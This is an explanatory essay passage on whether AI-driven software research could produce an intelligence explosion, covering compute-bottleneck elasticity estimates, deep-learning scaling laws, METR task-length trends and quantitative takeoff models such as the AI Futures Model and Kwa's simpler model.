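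The right answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Whitfill and Wu note one piece of statistical evidence for the second version. If raw computing power were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. This evidence is weak, however, because they had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third as large as training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, so adjusting for training computing largely adjusts for research computing too. The assumption also makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

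The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of computing power is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in all these checks, but 0.89 is below the threshold. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would cap progress at roughly 300 times today's pace. That cap would hardly matter early in an explosion, whereas an elasticity near zero would prevent one from starting.

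### Cheaper, smaller and better experiments

Davidson argues that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and acceleration again requires only that r exceed 1.

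A sceptic can answer that each useful experiment needs a fixed share of the company's computing power, say 1%. Better software lets each experiment train a more capable model, but the company can still run only 100 at a time. Davidson replies that researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that progress in algorithms has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips.

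The historical reply is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection. It is weaker evidence about a single company, which may have kept its number of large experiments steady by spending more on them as its models grew. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports University of Chicago research that is evidence against relying on smaller experiments. Roughly, the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. This fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI found this argument for a bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky, and saw plausible ways for automated researchers to overcome the bottleneck.

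Better researchers can also get more out of each experiment. They can choose more promising ideas, stop failing runs early and remove waste from the code. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Economists' estimates of σ usually measure the effect of adding workers, so they leave out gains from smarter or faster ones.

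Davidson also doubts that elasticity estimates from other industries apply to an intelligence explosion. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise it by many orders of magnitude. Studies covering longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory may take decades to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

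The formula gives another reason to doubt that σ is 0.7 for raw computing power. Both inputs play the same role in it, so it implies that a company with unlimited chips and the same staff could also progress only five times as fast. Yet AI companies have increased their computing power much faster than their staff for years, and they still pay heavily for more. The same conclusion is harder to draw about frontier-sized experiments, because their number has not grown in this way.

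Davidson thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, mainly because he finds a maximum pace below ten times today's implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He bases these judgements on conversations with researchers and on thinking through what they could do with abundant help. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

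### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) is more pessimistic about how far abundance in one input can make up for scarcity in another. He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He observes that computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if machines become infinitely good at some tasks and the rest stay as they are. If the automated tasks account for a share s of all spending, output rises by a factor of

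(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

as long as σ is below 1. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If σ is ½, infinitely productive software would therefore raise total output by only about 2%. If machines became infinitely good at a third of the economy, roughly all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, output would rise by 50%. At 0.3, the elasticity that Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would rise by 18%.

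The same formula applies to AI research, where Ho and Whitfill estimate that people account for about a third of spending. With unlimited research labour, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as today if σ is ½, and 2.6 times as fast if σ is 0.7. Even at 0.83, the bottom of Davidson's range, it would be 7.6 times as fast. Davidson's own calculation gives 32 times because it weights labour and chips equally. A sevenfold speedup would still be a large burst of progress, but it would fade as ideas got harder to find.

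Jones and Tonetti also simulate the whole economy, with automation producing new ideas and new ideas producing more automation. Growth speeds up for at least 50 years, but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues historical patterns. In a more extreme case, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last of the weak links.

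These dates are weak evidence about software-only feedback. The simulation's slow links are tasks that people still do, such as caring for patients at night, and an AI company can improve its algorithms without automating those tasks. Jones and Tonetti also chose their elasticity to describe tasks across the economy and did not estimate it for AI research. The weak-links argument applies to AI research only if experiments on scarce chips are essential to that research.

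Davidson denies that large experiments are necessary, or at least that every kind of progress needs them equally. He argues that there are several routes to more capable AI, including small experiments, better training data and better tools around a finished model, and that progress can continue if any one of them avoids the bottleneck. Jones's chain, by contrast, fails if any link fails. But ideas from any route still have to be tested, which takes some computing power, and nobody has measured how much the least demanding route would need.

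### Settling the matter by experiment

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly. They suggest, for example, randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing power and comparing how much they improve an algorithm. If those with a tenth as much computing power did almost as well, scarce chips would be a minor obstacle. To estimate σ, the organisers would also have to vary the amount of labour, perhaps by giving some teams more members or more help from AI.

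A second idea is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If most of the gains carried over, researchers could do much of their work in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues ran tests of this general kind, but only on very small models. Each test at the scale of today's leading models would need a training run that very few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill therefore don't expect experiments to settle the debate completely. A reader of their proposal doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research and preferred to study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks.

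Whitfill and Wu also announced plans for randomised trials to estimate σ. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from such a trial. In October 2026, Tadepalli still cited their 2025 paper on this bottleneck, left experiments out of the model and deferred the problem to future research.

Better records from AI companies would help in the meantime. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its computing power between uses, the kind of figure that Whitfill and Wu had to guess. But these records come from a company whose supply of chips is growing fast, and researchers disagree about how much of its recent acceleration this growth explains. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion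 in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

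## What deep learning's power laws say about diminishing returns

AI companies buy so many chips because larger training runs have reliably produced better models. Researchers describe this improvement with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas (usually power laws) relating a model's error to its size, data or training compute. These formulas have very steeply diminishing returns. Sceptics take this as a warning about self-improvement, while others reply that a tiny drop in error can mean a large gain in capability.

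### Halving the error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and tested them on text they had not seen. As long as model size and data did not run short, the loss L depended on training compute C as follows:

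L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3.4%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute, and halving it again takes another millionfold increase. The trend held over more than six orders of magnitude without bending, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The network's shape mattered much less than its scale. At a fixed size, a 40-fold change in the ratio of width to depth changed the loss by only a few per cent.

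Because loss is logarithmic, halving it from 6 to 3 raises the probability a model typically assigns to the right token from 0.25% to 5%, a twentyfold increase. As with Felten's chess ratings, how steeply returns diminish depends partly on the scale used to measure performance.

### A better recipe and a floor

Kaplan and colleagues advised companies to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much data. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier mistake to extrapolating from the early stages of training runs, which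 favoured large models with short training.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recipe on a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the older model Gopher, and was trained on four times as much text. Both models took the same compute to train, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Companies now often train small models on far more text than this recipe recommends, because small models are cheaper to run.

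The Chinchilla formula also includes a floor. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data, it is

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the error that no model could remove, since nobody can always guess which of several suitable words a writer will choose. For Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, so no amount of compute could halve it. But only 0.25 of that loss is above 1.69, and the formula implies that about 90 times the compute would halve this part. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the precision that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for their estimates, so the 90 is rough. It is still far less than a million, and much of the difference comes from measuring the error from 1.69 instead of from zero.

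### Ord's scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He rewrites the 2020 formula in terms of accuracy, which he defines as 1 divided by the loss. The compute required then rises as the 20th power of the accuracy. Computer scientists seldom see powers above 3 in methods they consider practical.

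GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was visibly better than the last, but Ord points out that in most fields, people would take such a rise in required resources as a sign that an approach was failing. Companies' published charts make this rise easy to miss because their compute axis is usually logarithmic, so a straight line means that each equal gain in quality multiplies the compute required.

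Ord concludes that AI has made impressive progress per year but poor progress per unit of resources. He cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. By these estimates, effective compute grew about 12-fold a year. If the 2020 law still held, that would lower the loss by about 12% a year, while better algorithms alone would lower it by only 5%. The steady progress of the past few years has therefore depended on exponentially growing inputs, and companies cannot quadruple their spending every year for long.

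He adds that better algorithms only reduce the resources needed by a constant factor and do not change the scaling exponent. This is his weakest point as an argument about self-improvement, which could consist entirely of such constant-factor gains. Ten threefold reductions multiply to a factor of about 59,000. Some advances also provide more than a constant factor. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale.

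Ord thinks scaling may still be worth the money, because the economic value of AI may rise much faster than its accuracy, especially if it can eventually replace a large share of human labour. He also thinks scaling might produce systems able to improve themselves for a while before the process levels off. Since people learn to think without reading the whole internet, he suspects that someone may find a method that scales far better.

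### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Since 2024, companies have also spent heavily on computation after the initial training, for reinforcement learning and for the thinking that reasoning models do before they answer. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of compute, whether the compute was used for training or for thinking.

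Each further point of accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute by a fixed factor. Ord described an extreme case in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A preview of OpenAI's o3 wrote about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle that his ten-year-old child could solve in a couple of minutes.

Scaling up reinforcement learning may have sped up progress temporarily. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase it 50-fold without raising the total very much. Once it takes up half, it can grow only about as fast as total compute. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had already observed that large increases in reinforcement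 learning had sped up progress somewhat but produced no very large jumps. The predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's measure of task length by November 2026.

### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

The main reply to the sceptical reading comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

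H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it would make the longest manageable task ten times as long. If people pay for finished projects, a model's value could grow quickly while its test scores seem to stall.

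When errors are rare, however, the formula puts H at even odds at about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the length of a task requires halving the error rate. If errors per step fell as slowly as the loss in the 2020 law, doubling the length would also take a million times the compute. The loss is a poor guide to how quickly the error rate falls, because much of it comes from unpredictable wording that doesn't affect whether a task succeeds.

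Sinha and colleagues therefore measured errors directly, on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. Yet even the best model was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, although Sinha and colleagues tested too few sizes to fit a scaling law.

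The models also got worse as the task went on. To find out why, the team put errors into the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Even models with over 200 billion parameters had this problem, but the reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The last experiment measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% success. DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six without writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, Claude's result implies an accuracy of 99.95% per step and GPT-5's implies 99.99%, so an extra 0.04 percentage points of accuracy let GPT-5 complete a task five times as long.

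These results show that the compounding is real, at least for a very simple task that an ordinary program does perfectly. Researchers can notice and correct their mistakes, which the formula does not allow for, but they also have to decide what to do next, whereas the models in the experiment were given each step. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

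### METR's task lengths

METR tracks task length on more realistic work, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to an AI's results to estimate the task length at which the AI succeeds 50% of the time. A thousand one-hour problems in a row do not count as a long task, because many workers could divide them up. By that standard, Sinha's sums would not count either.

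For models released between 2019 and early 2025, this length doubled about every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, the longest measured length was about five hours, and Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* having forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles every 3.6 months, growing about tenfold a year.

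For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbola. The doubling time has shortened since then, which could be an early sign of feedback or just a boost from reinforcement learning. A few noisy estimates, based on task sets that METR has changed over time, are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Time horizon is also an uneven unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was easier than it looked, but this cannot explain the fast growth since 2025, because the best models were already past 30 minutes by then.

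The exact lengths are much less certain than the trend. Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because METR had few tasks that long. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

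A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Ord has suggested that an AI's success rates fit a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. On that model, an AI that succeeds at 50% of tasks that take a person 40 hours would succeed at 80% of tasks that take about 13 hours, but would reach 99% only on tasks that take about 35 minutes.

The most serious weakness is that METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update therefore included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful.

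Ramez Naam, who made the complexity argument in 2014, thinks the gap between METR's chart and real work is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated length for the best models of September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models, the ratio was still 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. METR did not measure the long task lengths he extrapolated, and some of the requests from staff may have been impossible to fulfil. But even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, success on tidy tasks greatly overstates how much research an AI can do unaided.

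### The Epoch Capabilities Index and training compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of skills, and its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high. It then found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that record. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

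A steady rise in the index does not necessarily mean steady growth in ability, because nobody knows whether a one-point gain at 170 helps research as much as a one-point gain at 130. The table compares the public trends with the growth in compute.

| Measure | Approximate change per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 4-fold |
| Effective compute, by Ord's figures | 12-fold |
| Loss, if the 2020 law still held | 12% lower |
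| Epoch Capabilities Index, since September 2024 | 14 points higher |
| METR's task length, 2019 to early 2025 | 3.3-fold |
| METR's task length, latest estimate | 10-fold |

Until early 2025, task length grew about as fast as training compute. It now grows much faster than training compute and almost as fast as effective compute. If software has recently improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's highest estimate, effective compute has grown about 40-fold a year, much faster than task length. Either way, a year of progress that barely lowers the loss greatly increases task length.

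### From lower error to faster research

Scaling laws confirm that returns diminish when companies only add compute. Whether software-only feedback accelerates depends instead on how much extra research better models do and how much research the next improvement takes.

The first of these could vary enormously. Suppose better algorithms raise effective compute a thousandfold. If research output rose in proportion to Ord's measure of accuracy, it would be only 1.4 times as high. If it rose in proportion to task length, and task length kept pace with effective compute, it would be a thousand times as high. The first figure is probably too low, since the loss includes much that has nothing to do with research, and the second is probably too high, because METR's longest tasks leave out most of the judgement that research needs. Scaling laws don't determine where the true value lies between the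 two, so they can't show whether the returns parameter is above 1.

The other unknown is how often researchers will find methods with better scaling curves, since each scaling law describes one family of methods. Chinchilla's recipe got more from the same compute, and the Transformer made error fall faster as compute grew. With another advance like the Transformer, the present exponents would no longer apply. Constant-factor savings would still help, but researchers would need more and more of them for each further drop in error of the same size.

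## What quantitative models of AI takeoff predict

Scaling laws do not show how much more research a better AI gets done. People who model takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, therefore estimate or guess this amount. They combine it with figures for returns, bottlenecks and automation to calculate what follows. Many run a model thousands of times with inputs drawn from a range, then count how often each outcome occurs.

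### Davidson's compute-centric model and GATE

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 is the origin of most later ones. It builds on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that can do almost everything. Cotra let algorithms and chips improve at rates fixed in advance. In Davidson's model, the rates depend on research effort, and AI supplies a growing part of that effort:

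1. Companies buy more chips, and research improves both chips and software, so effective compute rises.
2. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in AI research and in the rest of the economy.
3. Research effort therefore grows faster than the number of researchers.
4. The extra effort improves chips and software further, with diminishing returns, in equations like those of Jones.

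Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, and his median estimate was about three years. This estimate depends most on the gap in effective compute between the two, and his central guess for that gap was 10,000-fold. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, as Ord's figures imply, AI would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.7 years without any feedback, and a 100-fold gap in half that time. Nobody could measure the actual gap because AI that can do all cognitive tasks did not exist.

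With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then advanced faster than he had assumed. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data move the model's median forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) takes the same approach and adds a model of the economy. Automation raises output, investors put some of that output into more chips, and the chips make more automation possible. With median inputs, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034. As in Davidson's model, the date depends heavily on how much training compute full automation is assumed to require. Both models also cover the period after AI has taken over all AI research, but AI Futures Project notes that their builders do not claim to model this period well. The models are therefore more useful for studying gradual automation than an intelligence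 explosion.

### Davidson and Houlden on the limits of software

Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 model starts where those two are weakest, with an AI that can do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. It has three main inputs:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once this AI takes over. Davidson and Houlden put it between 2 and 32 times.
- The returns parameter, r, starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.
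- The distance to the limits of software efficiency is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude.

"How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. The most important input is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

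The third input represents the sceptics' ceiling, because r falls as software nears its limits. If r starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with each tenfold gain in efficiency, reaching zero at the limit, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress stops accelerating. With the limit 6 orders of magnitude away, this happens when software is ten times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 460 times if the limit is 16 orders of magnitude away.

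The ceiling also limits total progress. Ten years of progress at 12-fold a year is almost 11 orders of magnitude, so a ceiling in the lower part of the range rules out the larger explosion no matter how high r is.

Nobody has measured the limit on software improvement. Davidson asked various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the brain and had others review their guesses, but he calls the estimates especially speculative. When a reader objected that the range was too narrow, he accepted that the true uncertainty is far larger. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions, and also on small ones if it extended further downwards.

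### AI 2027 and its successor

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from superhuman programming to superintelligence within a year. Their takeoff forecast divided that path into milestones. For each gap between milestones, they guessed how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided by the speed-up that AI would provide along the way. A gap that would take human researchers ten years takes about five months if research runs 25 times as fast.

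This forecast assumed no new chips. It implied an r of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, so each doubling of research speed took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before. The forecasters worked backwards to these values from their guess about the first gap, rather than estimating them from data on software. Both values are well above the two estimates from autumn 2026, which are close to 1.

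In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a replacement called the AI Futures Model. The model has three stages. First, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company. Then it catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, it improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

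Computing power for experiments is a bottleneck in this model, so faster coding helps less and less. The result therefore depends on how fast research taste improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. AI Futures Project estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on other measures. With modeller Eli Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone are not enough to shorten successive doublings of research speed, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in *AI 2027*.

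AI can still reach superintelligence if the feedback loop slows, because the company keeps buying chips. Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that it does so in under three years. Superintelligence here means an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the typical professional. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips, building factories and running the rest of the economy.

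The new model also added diminishing returns, which the older model of when AI would master coding had wrongly left out. The older model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, the growth rate of software efficiency would permanently double too. When ideas get harder to find, a single doubling of effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. Correcting this, together with lowering estimates of how much early AI helps researchers, moved the forecast date later by about two years. Accounting for computing power for experiments added about one more year.

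In August 2026, AI Futures Project added a delay for training runs to its model. A better algorithm doesn't speed up research until a company has trained an AI that uses it, so discoveries made during a long training run have to wait for the next one. The group found that the delay makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, suspected that the model still left out other steps, so he set a minimum of six months for the whole takeoff in a quarter of his simulations.

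### From acceleration to a fizzle

One disagreement inside the AI Futures Project is large enough to reverse the result. In Lifland's median case, the time for each doubling of research speed, compared with the last, is

b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.21

Progress speeds up if the feedback from better research taste is larger than the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

By August 2026, the modellers' estimates of how fast taste improves ranged from Lifland's 2.3, which he had just raised from 2.1, to Daniel Kokotajlo's 3. If the bottom number of 0.248 corresponds to an estimate of 2.1, and feedback strengthens in proportion to the estimate, then an estimate of 3 raises the bottom number to 0.354 and lowers b to 0.93. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months, and it leaves out new chips and any ceiling.

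| Rise in research speed | Taste improves at 2.1 | Taste improves at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| About 1,000-fold | 6.7 years | 1.8 years |
| About a million-fold | 50 years | 2.7 years |

The two cases are similar for the first year. In the full model, growing computing power would shorten the times in the middle column.

### A large effect without acceleration

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. Thomas Kwa made a version with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its main equation has a place for most of the sceptics' points:

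dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

- Automation is gradual. People concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do, so their effective number doubles when f is 50% and rises a hundredfold when f is 99%. AI never reaches 100%.
- Parallel work carries a penalty. Kwa's ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35. If it is 0.2, a hundredfold rise in effective labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast.
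- Research needs computing power as well as labour, which is what C^ζ represents.
- Ideas get harder to find at a rate set by β, which Kwa puts between 0.3 and 1.

The equation has no ceiling on software efficiency.

Another input, v, measures how quickly automation increases with effective compute. Once AI does most tasks, effective labour grows roughly as effective compute to the power v. Software progress on a fixed stock of chips then speeds up only if α × v exceeds β. In Kwa's ranges, α × v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so software progress on a fixed stock of chips always slows down.

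Even so, AI does 99% of AI research by 2032 in the median simulation. By 2035, in most simulations, software is at least a thousand times as efficient as today's and research output is at least 300 times as high. Growing computing power and a large but fading boost from automation are enough to produce these gains. A sceptic could therefore be right that software-only feedback does not accelerate and still badly underestimate how far AI will advance in ten years.

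The date is most sensitive to β and v. To go from automating half of research tasks to 99%, AI needs about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range for v, and about 240 million times as much at the slow end. At the 13-fold yearly growth he assumes for early 2026, that would take 2.7 or 7.5 years. He thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That is too confident, since he calls his own ranges "basically educated guesses".

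### Guesses in, forecasts out

The main criticism of all these models is that their precise outputs depend on judgement. AI Futures Project concedes that only some of its inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It replies that forecasters who use no model are also guessing, and that a model at least lets readers see the guesses and replace them.

That is a fair defence of building models, but it does not make the percentages reliable. If modellers choose an input's range by intuition and 38% of simulations show acceleration, the 38% still largely reflects their intuition. The models are more useful for identifying which inputs matter.

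Another objection is that the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The original AI Futures Model extrapolated METR's measure of task length to predict when AI would master coding. One input determines whether each doubling of that length is easier than the last, and according to METR's note, changing it could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate this input reliably, because task length is too poorly defined.

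Kokotajlo found a smaller effect with his own settings. Replacing the faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential one delayed full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Also using the recent doubling time of about four months moved the date to 2030. He preferred the faster curve because under an exponential one AI never beats people at tasks of every length, and he expects that it eventually will. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but not necessarily soon.

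The modellers have since reduced their reliance on this curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2 in August 2026, guessed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and thought AI could replace all the programmers once uplift reached 20. The part above 1 would then take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which gives May 2028. If uplift was only 1.04 in August 2026, roughly his lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

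All three methods gave similar dates, which the modellers found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for each, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also use mostly the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be.

The models are hard to check against history. Kwa thinks a test on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. AI Futures Project compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and judged that progress was roughly 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. This is a respectable record for a bold forecast, but the forecasters assessed themselves, and the comparison covers only the years before the predicted explosion. The equations for the explosion apply to AI systems far more capable than any for which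 data exist. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff predictions less than its dates, and thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more for now than better values for the inputs.

### Forecasts in November 2026

Forecast dates moved earlier during 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes how many forecasters revised their dates again in November after METR reported faster progress at Anthropic.

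One of them was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

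Patel's main reason is the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. He accepts that AI is much better at proving given statements than at inventing new theories, but he thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand, whereas AI companies mainly want whatever makes training more efficient or models smarter. Many advances of that kind come from persistence and combining existing ideas. For example, he cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

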